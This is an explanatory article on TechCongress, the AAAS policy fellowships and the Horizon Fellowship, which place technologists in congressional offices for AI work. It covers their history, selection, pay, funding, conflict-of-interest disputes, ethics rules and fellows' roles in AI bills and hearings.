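# TechCongress and Other Fellowships That Place Technologists in Congress for AI Work

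## Why Congress borrows technologists and how the programs began

The United States Congress employs few scientists and engineers, and outside organisations have been lending it some for more than fifty years. These fellows work in a congressional office, called the host office, for a fixed term, usually a year. The host office directs their work, and an outside program pays their salary. Fellows research technology questions, explain them to members and colleagues, draft bills and prepare hearings, much as permanent staff do. The most important programs for artificial intelligence (AI) are TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists in Congress; the Science and Technology Policy Fellowships (STPF) of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which place scientists across the federal government; and the Horizon Fellowship, which places specialists in AI and other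 emerging technologies in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.

A host office is either a personal office, which is the small staff of a single representative or senator, or a committee. Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, a report for the Congressional Research Service (Congress's research arm), put the average House office at 15 people, with only about eight of them in Washington. Those eight cover every subject that comes before the House. Travis Moore, who later founded TechCongress, helped guide one California congressman's work on technology, health care and the environment, according to New America's short biography *Travis Moore*.

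Committees do most of the detailed drafting and investigation, and their staff can specialise. Lenhart (2026), in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*, traces these jobs to a 1946 law that let each standing committee hire experts in its own field without regard to party. A 1970 law then reserved a share of the posts for the minority party. Committees today have a majority staff, who work for the chair, and a minority staff, who work for the senior member of the other party. Lenhart, a former technologist and aide in Congress, illustrates what committee staff can do with the House antitrust subcommittee's investigation of Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook. Over 16 months in 2019 and 2020, the subcommittee collected almost 1.3 million documents and interviewed more than 240 people, which is more work than any personal office has the staff to do.

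### The loss of committee staff

The House as a whole employs slightly more people than it did in the 1970s. The committees are where it lost them, as Petersen's counts show:

| House staff | 1977 | 1992 | 1994 | 1995 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committees | 1,891 | 2,233 | 1,947 | 1,258 | 1,170 |
| Personal offices | 6,556 | 6,932 | 7,284 | 6,502 | 6,680 |
| Leadership offices | 62 | 106 | 112 | 125 | 188 |
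| Officers and officials | 271 | 537 | 521 | 818 | 1,190 |
| All, including commissions | 8,831 | 9,836 | 9,891 | 8,724 | 9,247 |

The number of committee staff peaked in 1992, fell by 35 percent between 1994 and 1995, and has never recovered. In 2023 it was just over half the peak. Republicans had campaigned in 1994 on the Contract with America, which promised to cut committee staff by a third, and Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker, made the cut in the rules package on the opening day of the new Congress. Lenhart argues that the change also moved power from the committees to the Speaker's office. Leadership staff did triple between 1977 and 2023, but the growth was fairly steady and began long before Gingrich became Speaker.

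Petersen took these figures from House telephone directories, which may omit people or list the same work under different headings in different years. The number of House officers and officials, who handle administration, rose by almost 300 in the year the committees lost 689 people, so some of the lost committee staff may have been reclassified and kept their jobs. The counts also don't distinguish clerks from experts or engineers from lawyers. They show that Congress has fewer people in the places where specialists used to work, but the evidence that it was short of technology expertise in particular is testimony, mostly from people who worked there. Moore told Politico's Brendan Bordelon that some sectors, such as health care, had decent representation among the staff but technology did not (Bordelon 2023, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*).

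### The Office of Technology Assessment

Until 1995, a committee with no technical staff could turn to the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research office that belonged to Congress. Accounts differ on when OTA began. Congress passed the founding law in October 1972 but did not fund the office until fiscal year 1974, when it provided $2 million and OTA reported a staff of 42. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) dates the office from the law, while *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) gives 1974. Writers often say OTA lasted 23 years, counting from the law to the closure.

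Members wanted the office because they felt outmatched by the executive branch. Federal agencies proposed most of the new technology programs and supplied the experts who testified in favour of them. Representative Chuck Mosher told the House in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies."

The OTA's design kept either party from capturing it. A Technology Assessment Board of six senators and six representatives, with each group split evenly between the parties, set the office's policies. The director sat on the board without a vote, and the chair alternated between the two chambers. The office could begin a study only if a committee chair or the board requested it, or if the director chose to after consulting the board. A committee chair could also make a request on behalf of the committee's senior minority member. The board had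 to approve finished reports, according to Transformer's 2026 article *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. The full report then went to the committee that had requested it, and a summary went to every member of Congress. The reports laid out the issues but did not recommend a policy. The office produced about 750 of them, including background papers, technical memoranda and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments.

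Congress stopped funding the OTA in 1995, during the same drive to shrink government that cut House committee staff by about a third. Critics mainly argued that the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), the Congressional Research Service, the National Academies or universities could do the same work. They also called the OTA's reports slow, costly and sometimes biased. Moran describes the closure as an attack by the conservative movement on a source of facts that industry did not control. The timing supports that reading, but doubts about the office were older and came from both parties. In 1979 Senator Jim Sasser, a Democrat who chaired the subcommittee that funded the OTA, said that colleagues' recurring questions made him wonder whether Congress needed it. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, but attempts to revive it have failed.

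A fellow is a poor substitute for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which served both parties in both chambers. But the OTA's studies were too slow for much of the legislative calendar, which was one of the complaints against it. A fellow works under the direction of one congressional office and is there to answer questions about a bill that is moving that week.

### How the programs began

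The oldest program began when Congress was adding experts. Seven fellows went to Capitol Hill in 1973, according to the STPF alumni network's *Who We Are*. That was a year after the law that created the OTA and two decades before the staff cuts, so the shortage after 1995 can't explain why scientists first went to work there. AAAS later extended the program to the executive branch, which came to take most of the fellows. The program now has more than 4,000 alumni.

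TechCongress grew out of the shortage. Moore was legislative director for Representative Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, when the House took up the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act, a bill to let companies and the government exchange information about cyberattacks. He had to work out Waxman's position but could not follow the technical questions. "There wasn't anyone in Congress that could answer those questions for me," he told Bordelon. He asked a large technology company for help, which made him uneasy because such companies have a stake in the bill. Roll Call's *Bridging Technology and Policy One Fellow at a Time* (2015) says he concluded that Congress lacked technical expertise during the debate over surveillance by the National Security Agency, and FedScoop's *Congress needs more tech expertise. This fellowship is trying to help out* mentions both episodes. The two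 debates overlapped, so the accounts are compatible.

Waxman retired in January 2015. Moore had models to copy. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation had long sent health experts to Congress on fellowships, and the White House had begun to recruit technologists from private companies for short stints. He launched TechCongress on October 1, 2015, inside the Open Technology Institute at New America, a Washington think tank. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, provided the first funding. Moore told Roll Call that he wanted to build "an ecosystem of translators", people who understand both technology and government.

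Gabrielson reported in *TechCongress fellowship aims to translate language between tech, legislative communities* that the first class had two fellows, John Costello and JC Cannon, chosen from 213 applications. They started work at the beginning of 2016. Costello was a Chinese linguist who studied how China uses cyber operations and intelligence. TechCongress left New America in 2021 and became an independent nonprofit.

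The Horizon Fellowship began with Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz finances and that has since been renamed Coefficient Giving. In 2021 it advertised a technology policy fellowship for the following year. While Moore had wanted technologists in Congress for whatever subject came up, Open Philanthropy chose its subjects beforehand, chiefly AI and biotechnology, because it considered their long-term effects on society one of its top priorities. It also wanted to help people with the same interests try out a career in government policy. It had reason to expect that congressional offices would take fellows, because TechCongress had received seven placement offers for each fellow it selected in 2020, and a hundred offices had shown interest in AAAS's 30 congressional fellows in 2019.

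Open Philanthropy committed $2,869,940 to the first cohort of 15. According to its list, only two fellows went to Congress, both in the Senate. Max Katz joined the office of Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and Julia Pan joined the Commerce Committee's subcommittee on space and science. Three others joined federal agencies, and ten went to think tanks and research centers. In 2022 the program became the Horizon Fellowship under a new nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy was also the institute's initial funder, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*.

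OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the next summer senators were working on AI legislation. That July Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised Microsoft's chief executive and also advised OpenAI, had dinner with Sudip Parikh, the head of AAAS. AAAS took one class of fellows a year. Mundie told Bordelon he had argued that if the coming class had no AI specialists, the next chance would be September 2024, and Congress might have made its main decisions by then. Parikh agreed, though AAAS seldom built fellowships around a single issue. By October 2023 six AI fellows were working in Senate offices, with AI companies paying part of the cost. AAAS called them the Rapid Response Cohort in AI. For 2026-27 it changed the name to the Legislative Branch Cohort in AI (Vanderbilt University, *STPF Application Is Now Open*, 2025).

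### The programs' present size

TechCongress had placed nearly 140 technologists in Congress by June 2026, according to its program manager Khan in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*. Fifteen of them began in January 2026.

Horizon has grown faster, though much of that growth has been outside Congress. The Horizon Institute for Public Service's early 2026 job notice, *Senior Program Associate*, lists more than 80 full-time placements since 2022 and another 35 fellows in training or placement for 2026, the largest cohort so far. Those totals include agencies and think tanks. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted 15 fellows in Congress when it was written, nine with Republicans and six with Democrats.

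AAAS remains the largest of the three but has shrunk sharply since 2023, when it had more than 270 fellows across the government. AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026) lists 148 fellows for 2025-26, including 102 in the executive branch and 38 in Congress. Six of the 38 were in the AI cohort, the same number as in 2023. AAAS does not explain the decline, except to note that class size shifts in the first months while fellows wait for security clearances.

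Clearance delays are unlikely to explain a loss of more than 120 people. Congress is also unlikely to explain it, because it had about 30 of the program's fellows in 2019 and has more now. Nearly all of the loss must therefore have come from the executive branch, where the Trump administration cut staff and budgets heavily in 2025. The administration also dismantled the Agency for International Development, which once hosted AAAS fellows and is not on the list of 2026-27 hosts in AAAS's *STPF Program Managers*. Federal cuts are the most likely cause, and they seem to have spared the fellows in Congress.

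In the spring of 2026, AAAS and TechCongress together had about 53 fellows on Capitol Hill, not counting Horizon's. By comparison, House committees lost 689 staff members in 1995 alone. Only some of the 53 fellows worked mainly on AI, because AAAS recruits from every science and the TechCongress class also advises on cybersecurity, data privacy, export controls and energy, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*.

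## Choosing, placing and paying a fellow

TechCongress picks its fellows over the summer, and they start in Washington the following January. Applications for the 2027 class closed on June 25, 2026. According to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*, each applicant writes an essay on qualifications, an essay on motives and a memo on a technology policy question. The memo comes closest to a test of the job, because congressional staff use memos to brief members and recommend positions. Applicants also send a résumé without their name or photograph, so the first reviewers don't know whose application it is. TechCongress then holds a 20-minute and a 45-minute interview and checks references before making offers. The process takes eight to ten weeks. Applicants may use AI, though Khan warns that reviewers notice when a chatbot has answered the personal questions.

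Applicants must understand how technology works and be able to explain it to people who don't. They don't need a computer science degree or government experience, and TechCongress has taken journalists, geneticists and economists as well as engineers. Fellows must be US citizens or qualify for Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, which defers deportation for some immigrants who came to the country as children.

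There are two tracks. A job notice from TechCongress (2026) gives the terms for 2027, and TechCongress' application page for the previous class gives the 2026 stipends:

| | Early-career fellow | Senior fellow |
|---|---|---|
| Experience since first degree | 2 to 6 years | 8 years or more |
| Term in 2027 | January to October | January to December |
| Optional paid extension | Two weeks | One month |
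| Stipend, 2026 class (annual rate) | $73,500 | $96,750 |
| Stipend, 2027 class (annual rate) | $78,000 | $100,600 |

Graduate study counts as experience, and people with seven years of experience can apply to both tracks. An early-career fellow receives $6,500 a month, according to TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*, or $65,000 for the ten months. TechCongress adds up to $425 a month for health insurance, up to $2,000 each for moving, first-month housing and travel, and $500 for professional clothes.

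Moore told Bordelon that "it is a red flag for us" when people apply wanting to work only on crypto or only on AI. He was explaining how TechCongress avoids conflicts of interest, and someone who will work on only one subject may have come to promote a position on it. The concern is also practical, because a small House office can rarely spare anyone to work only on AI. Stephen Duraiswamy, a 2026 fellow with Representative Matt Van Epps, covers space, cybersecurity, energy, the environment, financial services, trade and education. By the summer of 2026 TechCongress listed an AI Security Fellowship among its programs, so it may have softened its view since 2023.

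### Finding an office

Sixteen fellows arrived in January 2026 for three weeks of orientation, according to TechCongress (2026). They spent the first week on the structure of Congress, the jurisdictions of committees and the path of a bill. In the second week they learned to write memos and letters and to plan a hearing, and former fellows described to them past work on algorithms and data privacy. Toward the end they worked out which offices might suit them. On January 29 TechCongress held a launch event on Capitol Hill, which Horizon fellows also attended. There its own fellows met staff from offices interested in hosting.

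Interviews followed in February and March. TechCongress arranges meetings but doesn't assign fellows to offices. Fellows decide which offices to approach, and the offices decide whom to take. Each fellow then reports to a senior aide, such as a legislative director. Committees that require security clearances may be reluctant to take fellows, since fellows don't need a clearance to join the program.

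The search for an office takes up a good part of a short term. TechCongress's standard schedule allows three weeks, but in 2026 the search ran through March. An early-career fellow who joined an office at the end of that month had seven months left before the regular term ended in October.

The list of hosts that TechCongress published in April has 15 names, and TechCongress does not explain what happened to the sixteenth fellow. Eight of the 15 went to Democratic hosts and six to Republican ones. The other, La Chiara Landrum, joined the House Appropriations Committee to help modernize its proceedings, but TechCongress does not say whether she works for the majority or the minority. The program aims to place equal numbers with each party. If Landrum works for the Republican majority, the split is eight to seven, the closest to equal that 15 fellows allow. TechCongress had hoped to recruit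 up to 20 fellows, ten for each party.

Nine of the 15 fellows have AI in their portfolios, five with Democrats and four with Republicans, and all nine also cover other subjects. Jeremy Yu, for example, works on AI, power transmission and data centers for Representative Julie Fedorchak. Nine may be an undercount, because TechCongress does not list AI among Alexander Koch's subjects. He works on export controls and semiconductors for the Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and that work bears directly on who can buy AI chips. Five of the 15 joined House committees, and the other ten went to personal offices.

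### How AAAS and Horizon differ

AAAS classes start in the autumn. More than 130 people applied for the AI cohort's six places in 2023. In 2025, more than 230 applied for six places, or at least 38 for each place. AAAS chose the first AI fellows itself. It also helps to place fellows from more than 30 partner organizations, but it neither selects nor pays most of these fellows, so their pay varies with the sponsor. The American Nuclear Society, one of the partners, paid its 2016 fellow $60,000, according to *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group.

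Horizon's fellowship was originally modeled on the other two. In 2021 the organizers of Open Philanthropy's original program, posting online as Technology Policy Fellowship, promised the same individual training and help finding a placement. They also accepted non-citizens who already had the right to work. A fellow and a host can agree to extend the placement by a year. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, has said Horizon does not direct fellows to particular offices.

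### Who pays

Moore told Bordelon in 2023 that TechCongress had stopped taking corporate money when it became independent two years earlier. Its known grants since then fit that account. The Knight Foundation gave $2.25 million in 2022, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *TechCongress Congressional Innovation Fellowship* (2021), a directory entry that its editors have since updated. Hewlett Foundation's *TechCongress* (2024) records $250,000 over two years, and Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* records $450,000 in 2023 and another $450,000 in 2026. Impala's *TechCongress Foundation* also lists the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, through which many wealthy people in technology give, as a funder in 2024. A grant from that foundation doesn't identify the original donor, so TechCongress can be free of corporate money and still depend partly on wealth made in the industry.

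A fellowship program costs much more than its stipends. TechCongress had a 2024 budget of about $2.9 million, according to Impala, and placed 14 fellows the following year, so it spends very roughly $200,000 per fellow. Open Philanthropy's grant for the first 15 Horizon fellows came to about $191,000 per fellow.

Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 percent of the funds for the AAAS AI cohort. The rest came from foundations, nonprofits and individuals, including $150,000 that Horizon had left over. Mundie helped raise the corporate money by writing to friends, many of whom ran AI companies, and he contributed a small amount himself. He said he had acted on his own initiative. OpenAI confirmed that he had not acted on its behalf, and Microsoft declined to comment. None of the five companies funded AAAS's wider fellowship program that year.

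Horizon has relied heavily on funding from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Washington Examiner reported that their foundation, Good Ventures, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, in addition to Open Philanthropy's grant for the first class. Zwetsloot says Horizon is now independent of Open Philanthropy, but he did not answer when Politico asked what share of its budget still came from there.

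### The conflict-of-interest argument

Critics first point to the sponsors' stake in AI law. The five companies sell products that Congress may regulate. Open Philanthropy sells no such products, but Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described its ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, which do. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million, one of its officers sat on Anthropic's board, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Fellows backed by these sponsors joined offices that were writing AI bills. Senators Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds, two of the majority leader's three main lieutenants on AI, each had one fellow from Horizon and another from the AAAS cohort.

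Tim Stretton, who directs POGO's work on congressional oversight, argued that fellows should not draft laws or advise members on subjects where their backers stand to gain. He said most people would object if large banks paid for staff on the Banking Committee. He regards the arrangement itself as a conflict of interest, even if no one gives the fellow instructions.

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected to paying fellows through Horizon, an intermediary, because he thought it looked like an attempt to hide who was backing them. He wanted full disclosure. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that experts backed by Open Philanthropy would steer members toward speculative catastrophes and away from bias, misinformation and privacy. She thought they might also promote licenses for advanced AI that only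 a few large companies could obtain.

AAAS, Horizon and the funders replied that funders do not select or place fellows. That answers the charge of direct control, but a funder can still decide which subject gets a fellow. AAAS had an AI cohort in 2023 because an adviser to Microsoft and OpenAI asked for one. At Horizon, the funder's priorities also affected the original selection. The 2021 application included an essay on how the applicant's plans fitted Open Philanthropy's goals, and the organizers wrote that they especially wanted people who shared its focus on long-term effects. They also said they did not expect applicants to hold a particular worldview, and Horizon says it does not screen for belief in long-term AI risk. Still, people who chose their careers because of catastrophic risk will probably raise it more often than other technologists.

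Senate offices answered that members set the policy and senior aides supervise the fellows. Members do decide how to vote, but supervision is a weaker protection for technical advice, since an office often takes a fellow because nobody else on the staff can judge the subject.

Moore's defense was that people who understand technology are "firmer checks on special interests." This is the most persuasive of the replies because it compares fellows with what offices do without them, as when Moore himself called a technology company for help. But the argument supports having fellows without showing that companies should pay them, and TechCongress has placed fellows without corporate money.

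Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, also disputed Raji's claim about licensing. He said that rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest companies and spare smaller ones. OpenAI's chief executive had urged Congress to adopt licensing, while an Anthropic co-founder said it looked like "picking winners." This disagreement between the companies makes it hard to argue that the fellows served a single industry interest. The critics also have not identified an AI fellow who changed a bill to suit a sponsor.

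Critics in Politico had feared that Horizon fellows would help the leading AI companies. In 2025 the Washington Examiner suggested nearly the opposite, that fellows were helping to restrict the sales of one of them, the chipmaker Nvidia. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. Many effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement with close links to Horizon's funders, favor limits on chip exports to China. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that host offices direct the fellows' work. The timing is at most weak evidence that the fellow influenced the bill, since many security hawks with no link to Horizon want the same controls.

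### What the ethics rules allow

Politico said that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill, and the Washington Examiner later repeated this. The text of the law, from the U.S. Government Publishing Office, doesn't support the claim for members' offices or committees. The act's definition of a federal agency covers executive agencies, the courts and several bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. The government's personnel office can add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's office is not much like the bodies listed. The act can cover a Horizon fellow at the Defense Department, but in Congress, permission comes from each chamber's ethics rules.

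Since 1977, House rules have barred members from using private money for official work, a ban that extends to free labor. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) makes an exception for fellowships that mainly benefit the fellow's education and give no undue advantage to special interests. This helps explain why TechCongress calls its program an educational experience, and Khan compares it to a master's degree in Congress. But offices want fellows because they lack staff, which fits awkwardly with that educational condition. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Bordelon that better funding for offices would reduce the need for fellowships.

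House members may choose their fellows but may not raise money for programs that place fellows in their own offices. They also may not assign a fellow any duty that would directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor. A company may still pay a fellow's salary. In one of the manual's examples, a drug company's scientist may work for the Science Committee on her usual salary as long as she avoids legislation that would directly benefit her employer. Under that standard, the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation could place fellows "presented by" Google and Facebook with two House Democrats in 2023, provided the fellows' work did not help those companies. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center technology group, thought this was probably legal and almost certainly unethical.

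The Senate's restrictions are more specific. Under the Senate Ethics Committee's *Senate Ethics Manual* (2003), a fellow funded primarily by one company, individual or industry may not work on issues related to that funder's interests. When an umbrella organization runs the program, the committee considers all of the program's funding sources. The committee judges each case separately and advises offices to consult it before a fellow starts.

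The AAAS cohort did not clearly break the funding rule, because the AI industry supplied 35 percent of its funding, which is not "primarily." The first Horizon class seems more likely to have broken it, since one foundation paid for the class and one couple provided most of that foundation's money. Under the manual, a foundation's interests may be grounds for keeping a fellow off an issue, but the committee decides whether a view about AI risk counts as such an interest. Both programs also had to avoid the appearance of a conflict, which is a much vaguer standard.

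Senate Rule XLI, in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, also requires the supervisor of a privately paid fellow to report who pays the fellow and how much. The supervisor must file this report when the fellow starts, every quarter, and when the fellow leaves. A fellow who works full-time for more than 90 days in a year must also agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. The House collects no such reports, and its ethics committee concedes that it technically can't enforce House rules against people who are not employees.

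Compliance in the Senate has been poor. POGO's *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* (2016) reviewed 2,014 Senate forms and found that about 27 percent did not name the source of the fellow's pay. POGO's follow-up gives 16 percent for the same years, apparently because it counted only the supervisors' reports. Of the 26 fellows AAAS helped to place in the Senate in 2017-18, half filed both required forms. Even a complete form may name only the umbrella organization, because sponsors don't have to disclose their own donors. For example, a form could list AAAS as an AI fellow's sponsor without disclosing funding from Microsoft or Nvidia.

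POGO also found a case outside AI that shows what the rules are meant to prevent. Benjamin Reinke, the American Nuclear Society's 2016 fellow, worked for the Senate energy committee on a bill to support new reactors. The society had lobbied for provisions that went into the bill. POGO did not accuse the society of deliberately using him, and the society said it kept its fellows at arm's length.

### Questions for a host office

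Most of the responsibility falls on the office that accepts the fellow. These questions are worth settling before the fellow's first day:

- Who pays the fellow, and who funds the program behind the payment? Ask for names and shares, since the Senate form may show neither.
- Which bills matter to those funders? Write down what the fellow will stay away from, and if that covers most of the job, find another fellow.
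- Does the fellow have a job to return to, or shares in a company the office deals with? TechCongress requires a signed statement that there is no conflict, which also covers the finances of a partner or dependents. Its stipends fall below the pay at which fellows must file public financial disclosures, a threshold that Senate Ethics Committee (2021) put at $132,552, so the office has to ask.
- What may the fellow discuss with the sponsor? POGO pays for fellows of its own and limits its contact with them to pay, personnel matters and administration. It also publishes each stipend and has fellows agree not to work on anything that would benefit POGO.
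- Who will check the technical advice? If nobody on the staff can, the office needs an outside expert with different funding.
- What will the fellow learn? In the Senate, the supervising senator has to determine that the program is mainly educational.
- Has the office asked the ethics committee, and who will file the forms?
- When does the fellow leave, and who takes over the work?

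## What fellows did on AI bills, hearings and forums

Congressional offices publish bills, letters and questions under the member's name and seldom credit the staff who wrote them. Outsiders learn what fellows did mainly from the fellowship programs, the fellows' biographies and what host offices tell reporters. Those sources often show that a fellow worked in an office while it prepared an AI bill. Fewer show that the fellow helped with the bill, and it is very hard to show that Congress acted differently because a fellow was there.

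Even fellows find it hard to tell whether their work made a difference. Julie Lin, a former Microsoft hardware engineer who joined Senator Martin Heinrich's office as a fellow in 2022, told TechCongress that a bill can suddenly gain momentum and "sometimes you have no idea why, even if you're in it." As an engineer, she was used to having numbers that showed whether her work had made a difference, but she found few such numbers in policy work.

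### Hearings

Staff do most of the work of a hearing before it starts. They suggest witnesses to the chair, talk to those witnesses in advance and write a memo that explains the subject to members. They also draft opening remarks and questions, and afterward they send witnesses written follow-up questions. A fellow on a committee may work on all of this, while a fellow in a member's personal office usually prepares only that member's questions. Technical training probably helps most with the questions, because an executive can answer a loosely worded question about an AI system without revealing anything, and a member may not notice.

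The best-known AI hearing that involved a fellow took place on May 16, 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) lists the other witnesses as Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, played an AI-generated imitation of his own voice. *Senate Judiciary OpenAI Hearing* (Akin, 2023) reports that senators also discussed creating a national AI regulator, which Altman supported.

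TechCongress lists "helping organize" this hearing among its fellows' work, but it does not name the fellow or describe the help. The class lists in TechCongress' *June 2023 Congressional Innovation Fellows* show nobody in Blumenthal's office or on his subcommittee in 2022 or 2023. The closest match is a fellow from the June 2022 class who worked for the same committee's antitrust subcommittee. The fellow who helped may instead have changed offices, or TechCongress may be counting a former fellow who had taken a permanent job.

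The hearing drew much attention but did not produce a law. O'Brien (2023), in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*, reported that Congress showed no immediate sign of writing sweeping AI rules. Altman next testified in May 2025, before the Senate Commerce Committee. According to Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*, he now warned that ill-considered regulation could slow the United States in its race with China, and most of the senators were friendly.

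TechCongress makes bolder claims about its fellows' work on other subjects. It credits them with "driving enactment" of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which bans imports from the Chinese region of Xinjiang, with managing the investigation into a Facebook whistleblower's allegations, and with helping to draft the House antitrust subcommittee's report on the big technology companies. Lenhart, who has written about the subcommittee's investigation, was a TechCongress fellow there in 2020. The Altman hearing is the only item on the list specifically about AI. TechCongress raises money on its record, so it would have good reason to list an AI law if its fellows had helped to pass one.

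### Drafting bills

The Algorithmic Accountability Act is the AI bill with the best-documented link to a fellow. It covers software that companies use for important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. The current version would apply to companies with more than $50 million in revenue. They would have to test the software for bias, privacy risk and accuracy, and report the results to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, both before and after it goes into use, according to Legisletter's *S. 2164*.

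Under the 2023 version of the bill, the FTC would have published an annual report on automated decisions and built a public database where consumers could look up how companies used them. It could also have hired up to 75 people, according to Courthouse News' *Senate Dems eye new AI transparency regs*.

Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke, all Democrats, first introduced the bill in 2019. They revised it for 2022 after consulting experts and advocacy groups, as Tech Brew's *The Algorithmic Accountability Act is back* (2022) reported. The 2023 version added generative AI when companies use it for critical decisions. Wyden and Clarke introduced the bill again in 2025. TechCongress's class lists show which versions coincided with a fellow in one of the three offices:

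| Version | Senate bill | Introduced | TechCongress fellows in the sponsors' offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | S. 1108 | April 10, 2019 | None |
| 2022 | S. 3572 | February 3, 2022 | B Cavello (Wyden, 2021 class); Maia Hamin (Wyden) and Ro Encarnacion (Clarke), both January 2022 class |
| 2023 | S. 2892 | September 21, 2023 | Sophie Song (Wyden, January 2023 class) |
| 2025 | S. 2164 | June 25, 2025 | None |

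Hamin and Encarnacion could have had little to do with the 2022 text, because their class had only just started when the sponsors introduced it. Cavello's dates fit much better. Before joining Wyden's office, Cavello had worked on IBM's Watson AI system and led research at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings technology companies together with civil society groups. Cavello had no advanced degree and had largely ruled out working in government. A 2018 hearing in which Mark Zuckerberg had to explain to a senator that Facebook made its money by running ads helped change that, because it strengthened Cavello's wish to work on how society governs technology.

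In *Meet the Fellows 2021*, Cavello (2021) listed algorithmic accountability among the subjects of the fellowship, along with privacy, labor and disability rights. A later biography from Aspen Digital, where Cavello now directs work on emerging technologies, says Cavello "advised" Wyden on algorithmic accountability and wrote an analysis of the 2022 bill. TechCongress says Cavello "supported" the effort, and invited Cavello to present it to the 2026 class as a case study. These accounts are good evidence that Cavello contributed to the bill, but none says that Cavello wrote any of its text.

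Congress has not passed any version. Democrats controlled the Senate when the sponsors introduced the 2022 and 2023 bills, and neither got out of committee. The 2025 bill has seven cosponsors. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Wyden introduced it, and Legisletter's entry, last updated in June 2026, shows no action since. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The bills seem more likely to have stalled for lack of votes than because of poor drafting, since all the cosponsors named in *Lawmakers Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act* (Hendrix, 2022) were Democrats. A technologist can make a bill clearer and more workable, but can't do much to win votes for it.

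The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 had support from both parties and got further. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53 to 2 in July 2022. It was mainly a consumer privacy bill, but it also barred discriminatory uses of personal data and required some companies to assess their algorithms' potential harms. Kerry (2023), in *How privacy legislation can help address AI*, argued that these provisions could serve as a baseline for regulating AI. The Nexus of Privacy's *ADPPA's algorithmic impact assessments are too weak to protect civil rights* called the committee vote a milestone but argued for stronger assessments. It pointed to Clarke's version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act as a bill with broad support from civil liberties groups.

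Lacey Strahm, a TechCongress fellow in the June 2022 class, worked for the committee's Republican staff, then in the minority under Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers. TechCongress says she supported the work on national data privacy, and she too has presented it to new fellows as a case study. The committee leaders had released a draft at the start of June, so she arrived after the main bargain and perhaps only weeks before the committee's July 20 vote. That limits what she can have added before the vote, though she could have done more on the later negotiations.

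Those negotiations failed over two issues that had little to do with technical knowledge. The bill would have overridden most state privacy laws, and Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House and a Californian, said it did not guarantee the same protections as California's own law. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement was too weak. The House never voted on it.

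### The licensing framework

A harder case is the plan that Blumenthal and Josh Hawley of Missouri, the top Republican on Blumenthal's subcommittee, announced in September 2023. It was an outline for legislation, not yet a bill, that would require companies to get a government license to work on advanced AI. Blumenthal called it "a blueprint for a path forward" at the subcommittee's third AI hearing, where executives from Microsoft and Nvidia testified, according to his office's *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (2023).

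Blumenthal's office had a Horizon fellow for AI who, according to Horizon's website, had come directly from OpenAI, whose chief executive favored licensing. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reports that a spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was helping to develop the plan. The spokesperson said Blumenthal made "his own, independent decisions on policy" and put consumers ahead of industry.

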